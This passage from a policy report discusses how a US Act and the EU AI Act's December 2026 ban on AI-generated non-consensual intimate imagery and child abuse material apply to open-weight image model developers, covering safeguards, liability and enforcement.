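The Act does not define reasonable safeguards, and it is unclear what would qualify for open-weight models. An output filter that users can delete might count, since the developer did include one. But a court could decide that such a filter is unreasonable because it is widely known to be easy to remove, in which case filtering the training data would be a much better defence. The Act also doesn't specify who the developer is when someone makes the image with a derivative model. It could be the company that trained the original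 model, the hobbyist who modified it, or both.

Despite these uncertainties, the Act gives developers a financial reason to filter before release and to keep records of what they did. There appears to be no ruling yet on what counts as reasonable, so the incentive so far comes from the risk of a lawsuit rather than actual penalties.

### The European ban

The European Union's ban on AI systems that generate NCII or CSAM took effect on 2 December 2026. The European Commission's original proposal to amend the AI Act did not include the ban. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each added a version in 2026, and that the final text is more detailed than either.

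According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the ban covers systems designed to produce such material, and any other system that lacks reasonable, proportionate and effective safeguards if such outputs are "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible". The second category can include a general-purpose image generator. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* advises developers of image, video and audio models to prioritise filtering their training data and checking requests and outputs. Of these measures, only the data filtering would remain in effect in a downloaded copy.

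Two legal questions determine how strong a reason this gives open-weight developers. The first is whether publishing weights counts as supplying an AI system. The AI Act generally exempts free and open-source systems, but not from its outright bans. However, it distinguishes models from systems, and a model becomes part of a system only when someone adds components such as a user interface. A company that publishes bare weights could argue that the ban applies only to whoever builds an application with them.

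The other question is whether regulators will judge a model as released or after likely modifications. A well-filtered model might generate no abuse images when released but produce them after an hour of fine-tuning. People have made sexual derivatives of models for years, so this kind of modification is foreseeable. If regulators take such modifications into account, no current filter may be effective enough, and developers might keep their best image and video models closed. If they consider only the original release, filtering could be enough to comply even when people can cheaply undo it. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

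National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). Such fines matter to a company like Alibaba or Black Forest Labs but hardly threaten an anonymous hobbyist. Philipp Hacker, a professor of digital law quoted in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), expects the ban to at least make large companies think harder about safeguards.

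On the first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep nudification apps off their services. The requests came under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, and concerned the distribution of apps rather than the models behind them. Nine of the EU's ten most popular websites for undressing people in photographs were still accessible that day, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which summarises a Politico article. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the AI Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.
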